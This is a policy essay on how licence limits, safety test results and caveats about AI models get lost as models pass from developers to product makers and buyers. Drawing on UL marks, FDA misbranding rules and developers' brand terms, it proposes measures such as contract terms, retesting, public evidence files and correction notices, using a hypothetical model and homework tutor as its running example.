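AI developers often drop even text that a licence requires them to keep. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied models and datasets under licences that allow almost any use as long as people keep the licence text and copyright notice. Only 5.75% of applications built on models with complete notices preserved those notices. Copying a notice takes a minute and doesn't reduce sales, so developers may well be more likely to drop a caveat that makes a product less attractive.

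Limits on use disappear about as often. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Some AI licences forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decisions. When an application used a model with such a licence, it kept that type of licence in only 4.2% of cases. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder, a model that writes code, and declared a licence, 314 had dropped that type of licence.

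These figures may overstate the loss. The researchers compared licence labels, but an application's label may describe only its own code, so some developers may have followed the model's terms without the label showing it. The sample also covers only popular models whose developers had declared their training data. Developers have done so for about 7% of models on Hugging Face.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a model card. As developers fine-tuned one another's models, the cards tended to get shorter and to contain more template text. A claim record would probably deteriorate in the same way if each developer had to write a fresh summary, so businesses should pass on the original record.

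### Separate marks for components and finished products

The American safety-testing company UL has long used two marks to keep buyers of electrical equipment from mistaking a tested part for a tested product. Its Listing Mark is for complete products and for equipment that electricians install on site. Its Recognized Component Mark, a joined backward R and U, is for parts that a factory will build into something else. UL (2014) compares a listed product to a car and a recognized component to an engine.

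A recognised component comes with "conditions of acceptability", which state how a manufacturer may use it. For a contactor, an electrically operated switch, they may require that the terminals be wired only in a factory and that the spacing of the connections be checked inside the finished product. If an electrician assembles a control panel on site from recognised parts, UL does not count the panel as listed. UL tells inspectors to treat a product with only the component mark as unlisted.

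Larch 4.1 could have a component mark on the same principle, valid only for single messages in English with the standard filter. The tutor would get a product mark only after someone had tested the whole tutor. Component testing would still save work. UL says manufacturers use recognised parts partly to avoid repeating tests, and the tutor company could likewise rely on the developer's result for the model and concentrate on testing what it had added.

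Even with separate marks, sellers still blur the difference between a certified component and a certified product. ETC's *Secrets of Product Listing Part 3* (2018), a manufacturer's guide for buyers, lists phrases such as "It uses UL components" that sellers use to avoid admitting that a product has no listing. In a building, an inspector who knows the marks can catch this. Most schools have nobody with comparable training in AI, so an AI component mark might need a plain phrase beside it, such as "model only, product not tested".

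### Registration is not approval

American medical device law addresses a similar mistake. Companies that make devices for the US market generally have to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Section 807.39 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) states that registration "does not in any way denote approval" of a company or its products. A seller that uses its registration to create an impression of official approval is misbranding its device, which is illegal.

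*China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration “Certificates”* (Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) describes official-looking "FDA registration certificates" that businesses passed along the supply chain from manufacturer to importer. The FDA doesn't issue such certificates, and in March 2021 the agency asked 25 companies that produced them to stop.

*Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, found thirteen FDA warning letters since 2017 that cited the rule on registration. Twelve concerned masks and antibody tests during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some registration certificates stated that they did not mean FDA approval, but the FDA repeatedly found that these disclaimers did not correct the misleading impression because people could easily overlook them.

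A similar rule for AI might read: "Using a developer's model does not mean that the developer has tested or approved the product, and a seller may not suggest that it does." A regulator could enforce this against the maker of a talking bear without proving the bear was unsafe. The rule would have to cover logos and layout as well as words, since a large "Powered by" badge can suggest approval without stating it. It would not apply to a seller that calls its product safe without mentioning the model.

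### Five measures and who would pay for them

A claim record would have little effect unless somebody could insist on it. Five measures could support it, with different costs and enforcers.

| Measure | Who would bear most of the cost | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that pass limits on | Developers and product makers, in legal work | The other party to each contract |
| Rules on using a model's name | Developers, in monitoring; sellers, in lost advertising value | The developer, through its contracts and trademarks |
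| Retesting when the model changes | Product makers | Business customers by contract; advertising regulators if a claim lacks evidence |
| A public evidence file | The business making the claim, and whoever runs the register | A regulator, or an app store as a condition of sale |
| Correction notices | The business that made the error, then each seller below it | A regulator, or customers by contract |

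### Contract terms

A developer can require its customers to pass on a document. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product containing it, to include a copy of the agreement. But the agreement disclaims all warranties, leaves users to decide whether the model suits their purpose, and contains no test results, so a product maker could comply without passing on any information about the model's weaknesses. The developer of Larch 4.1 would have to attach the claim record itself.

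Enforcement is the main problem. If the tutor company deletes the limits, the developer can sue or cut off access, but it has little reason to act against a paying customer whose advertising also promotes the model. The school is misled, but it usually has no rights under the developer's contract. The contract could give schools a direct right to the record, and a large school district could make the record a condition of buying the tutor.

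Contracts also fail when nobody checks compliance. The July 2026 licence study warns dataset and model rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) analysed the licences of 1.7 million models. It found that developers increasingly use licences with behavioural-use clauses, and it calls for tools to track whether those clauses are followed. UK guidance on green claims already expects retailers to check what their suppliers tell them, and a contract could set out similar checks for AI.

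### Rules on a model's name

Developers already control how others use their brands. OpenAI's *Design Guidelines* forbid model names in app titles because OpenAI is concerned that they confuse users. A seller may state which model it uses, but must be "precise and accurate" and may not imply that OpenAI endorses the product. OpenAI can demand changes or withdraw permission.

Anthropic's *Trademark Guidelines* similarly forbid implying endorsement and require advance approval. Anthropic lets businesses that use its software for building agents add "Powered by Claude" to their product's name. Its *Legal and compliance* terms also let a company write in plain text that its product runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company may not modify Claude Code, so at least that part of the product remains as Anthropic released it.

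Meta's Llama 3.2 licence, by contrast, requires distributors to display "Built with Llama" prominently, and anyone who uses the model to create or improve another model for release must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. These rules help buyers trace where a model came from, but they also put the Llama name on models that others have altered and Meta may never have tested.

None of these rules requires a seller to disclose that the developer hasn't tested the product. Developers could easily add this requirement by letting the tutor company write "Runs on Larch 4.1" only if it also writes "The developer has not tested this tutor" in the same size of type. The burden would be small, but some sellers would stop naming the model, and buyers would lose a useful fact.

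A developer can enforce such a rule through trademark law as well as contracts. OpenAI, for example, has opposed another applicant's trademark at the US Patent and Trademark Office, citing its rights in "GPT" and "ChatGPT". Monitoring thousands of small sellers is harder. When FoloToy advertised GPT-5.1 after losing access to OpenAI's models, a consumer group raised the matter with OpenAI.

### Retesting when the model changes

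The tutor company would have to rerun its tests when the developer replaced Larch 4.1 or when the company itself changed the tutor's instructions, filter or tools. A full test after every small edit would be excessive, so the company could run 50 short conversations after a minor change and all 300 long ones after a change of model. It should also write some new conversations each time, because a team that sees the same questions repeatedly may improve the tutor only on those.

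Until it has the test results, the tutor company would have to keep using the old model or remove its claim. The developer can make this easier by announcing changes early and keeping both versions available for, say, three months. If it switches everyone to Larch 4.2 overnight, the tutor company can't test in time. The contract should require notice, because a small customer can't otherwise force the developer to give any.

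Fine-tuned models need the same treatment. Laufer and colleagues describe one IBM model with 146 descendants over five generations, some compressed and others fine-tuned. A record for the original would be weak evidence about a model four generations later, even if the later model still carried IBM's family name, "Granite".

Retesting costs product makers the most of the five measures, but it is the only one that produces new evidence about the product. An advertising regulator could enforce retesting indirectly by asking a company for evidence that its claim is true of the version now on sale.

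### A public evidence file

A public file would let outsiders compare a claim with the record behind it, and UL provides a precedent. UL Solutions' *The UL Component Recognition Classification* describes an online database where manufacturers can look up a component and its conditions of acceptability. UL also verifies individual marketing claims, and its *Verified Mark Usage Guidelines* require the mark to be large enough for people to read the claim and a unique identifier. For its environmental marks, UL wants the mark to appear only next to the certified product, not on company stationery or in vague places on a website.

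The tutor company could do the same by printing a record number beside its claim. A journalist or competitor could look up the number and find the test, its date and its exclusions. Public files would also make copied evidence easier to spot. In the Delve affair, someone found the repeated results only by comparing hundreds of leaked drafts.

Software companies could keep the record in a software bill of materials, an existing type of document that lists a program's components with their origins and licences. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues report that two common standards for these documents, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI models. The formats are useful only if people fill them in, and most model publishers on Hugging Face leave the existing field for training data empty. An app store or model-sharing site could refuse to display a safety claim without a record number,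 which would probably have more effect than another voluntary field.

### Correction notices

Suppose the developer of Larch 4.1 discovers in September that its staff misgraded the test. The graders counted twenty replies as refusals because they began with an apology, but the model then gave the harmful help. The correct result is 178 refusals out of 200, or 89%. The developer can correct its own website in minutes, but the 99% figure is already on the tutor's website and in schools' letters to parents.

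A correction rule would require the developer to notify every customer that received the record, and each customer would then notify its own customers. If the tutor company and the schools each forwarded 80% of the notices, only 64% would reach parents. The developer should therefore also update the public file, so that anyone who looks up the record number finds the correction even if a business in between didn't forward it.

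US medical device law has a comparable system. Its rules on reporting corrections and removals (2016) cover reports to the FDA, records of corrections that companies don't have to report, and public access to the reports. According to the FDA's *Labeling Requirements*, failing to give a required notification can make a device misbranded. For AI, the FTC has ordered notices in individual cases, but Workado's notice went only to subscribers, not to people who had used the free version.

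Developers that release a model for download often don't know who uses it, so they would have to post corrections in the public file and on the site that hosts the model. They may also fear that a correction will be used against them in court, as OpenAI's past admissions were in Florida. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by treating a prompt correction as a reason to lower the penalty, as the UK's competition authority does when a business corrects a claim before an investigation begins.

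### If nobody reads the disclosures

Consumers rarely read the small print. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Parents are unlikely to be much keener to read a record about a homework tutor, and the FDA's experience with overlooked disclaimers supports this.

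This objection is strong against any rule that lets a seller print "safe" and put the limits behind a link. It is weaker against the claim record, whose main readers would be the person who writes the tutor's advertisements, the school official who buys the tutor, and the regulator who investigates a complaint. The list of forbidden claims protects even a parent who never opens the record, because the parent doesn't see "safe for children" at all.

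This approach still depends on professionals reading the record, and they don't always read such documents either. DeepDelver reported that large customers had ticked a box without opening a SOC 2 report. A one-page record is easier to read than a long audit report, and a school could require its buyer to copy the exclusions into the purchase form, so that at least one person has seen them.

### Trade secrets

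Developers can reasonably object to publishing their test questions. Other companies could train models to pass the test, and 200 requests about weapons and fraud might suggest ways to misuse a model. The record needs only the number and type of requests, the conditions, the result and who graded it, with perhaps a few mild examples. An outside auditor could inspect the full set under a confidentiality agreement. The record can also leave out the model's weights and the tutor company's instructions.

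A product maker may also want to hide which model it uses, because competitors could copy the choice. For a similar reason, under US device rules, the FDA withholds the brand names of some contract manufacturers' and private-label products from its public list if the names would reveal a confidential business relationship. The tutor company could have similar protection as long as it advertised only its own tests. If it wanted credit for Larch's 99%, it would have to name Larch, because nobody can check an unnamed model's result.

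### Cost

Reviewing the test's 300 long conversations at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, or £2,000 at £40 an hour. A company with 100,000 pupils would pay 2p per pupil, but one with 500 would pay £4. If the small company changed models five times in a year and retested each time, it would pay £20 per pupil, which could be more than it earns from each one. Strict retesting could therefore favour large companies, including developers that make their own tutors.

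A group of schools or a trade association could pay for one set of test conversations for small companies to share, although each company would still have to run it on its own tutor and have someone grade the replies. A company could also change models less often, or make a smaller claim such as "Runs on Larch 4.1", which requires only a record of which model is in use.

The easiest way to comply with disclosure rules is to make no safety claim. A tutor company that did so would need no claim record and no retests, even though its tutor might be more dangerous than a competitor's that had failed a published test. The rules can stop that company from using Larch's 99% as a claim about its own tutor, but only a separate safety rule could make it test a product that children use.
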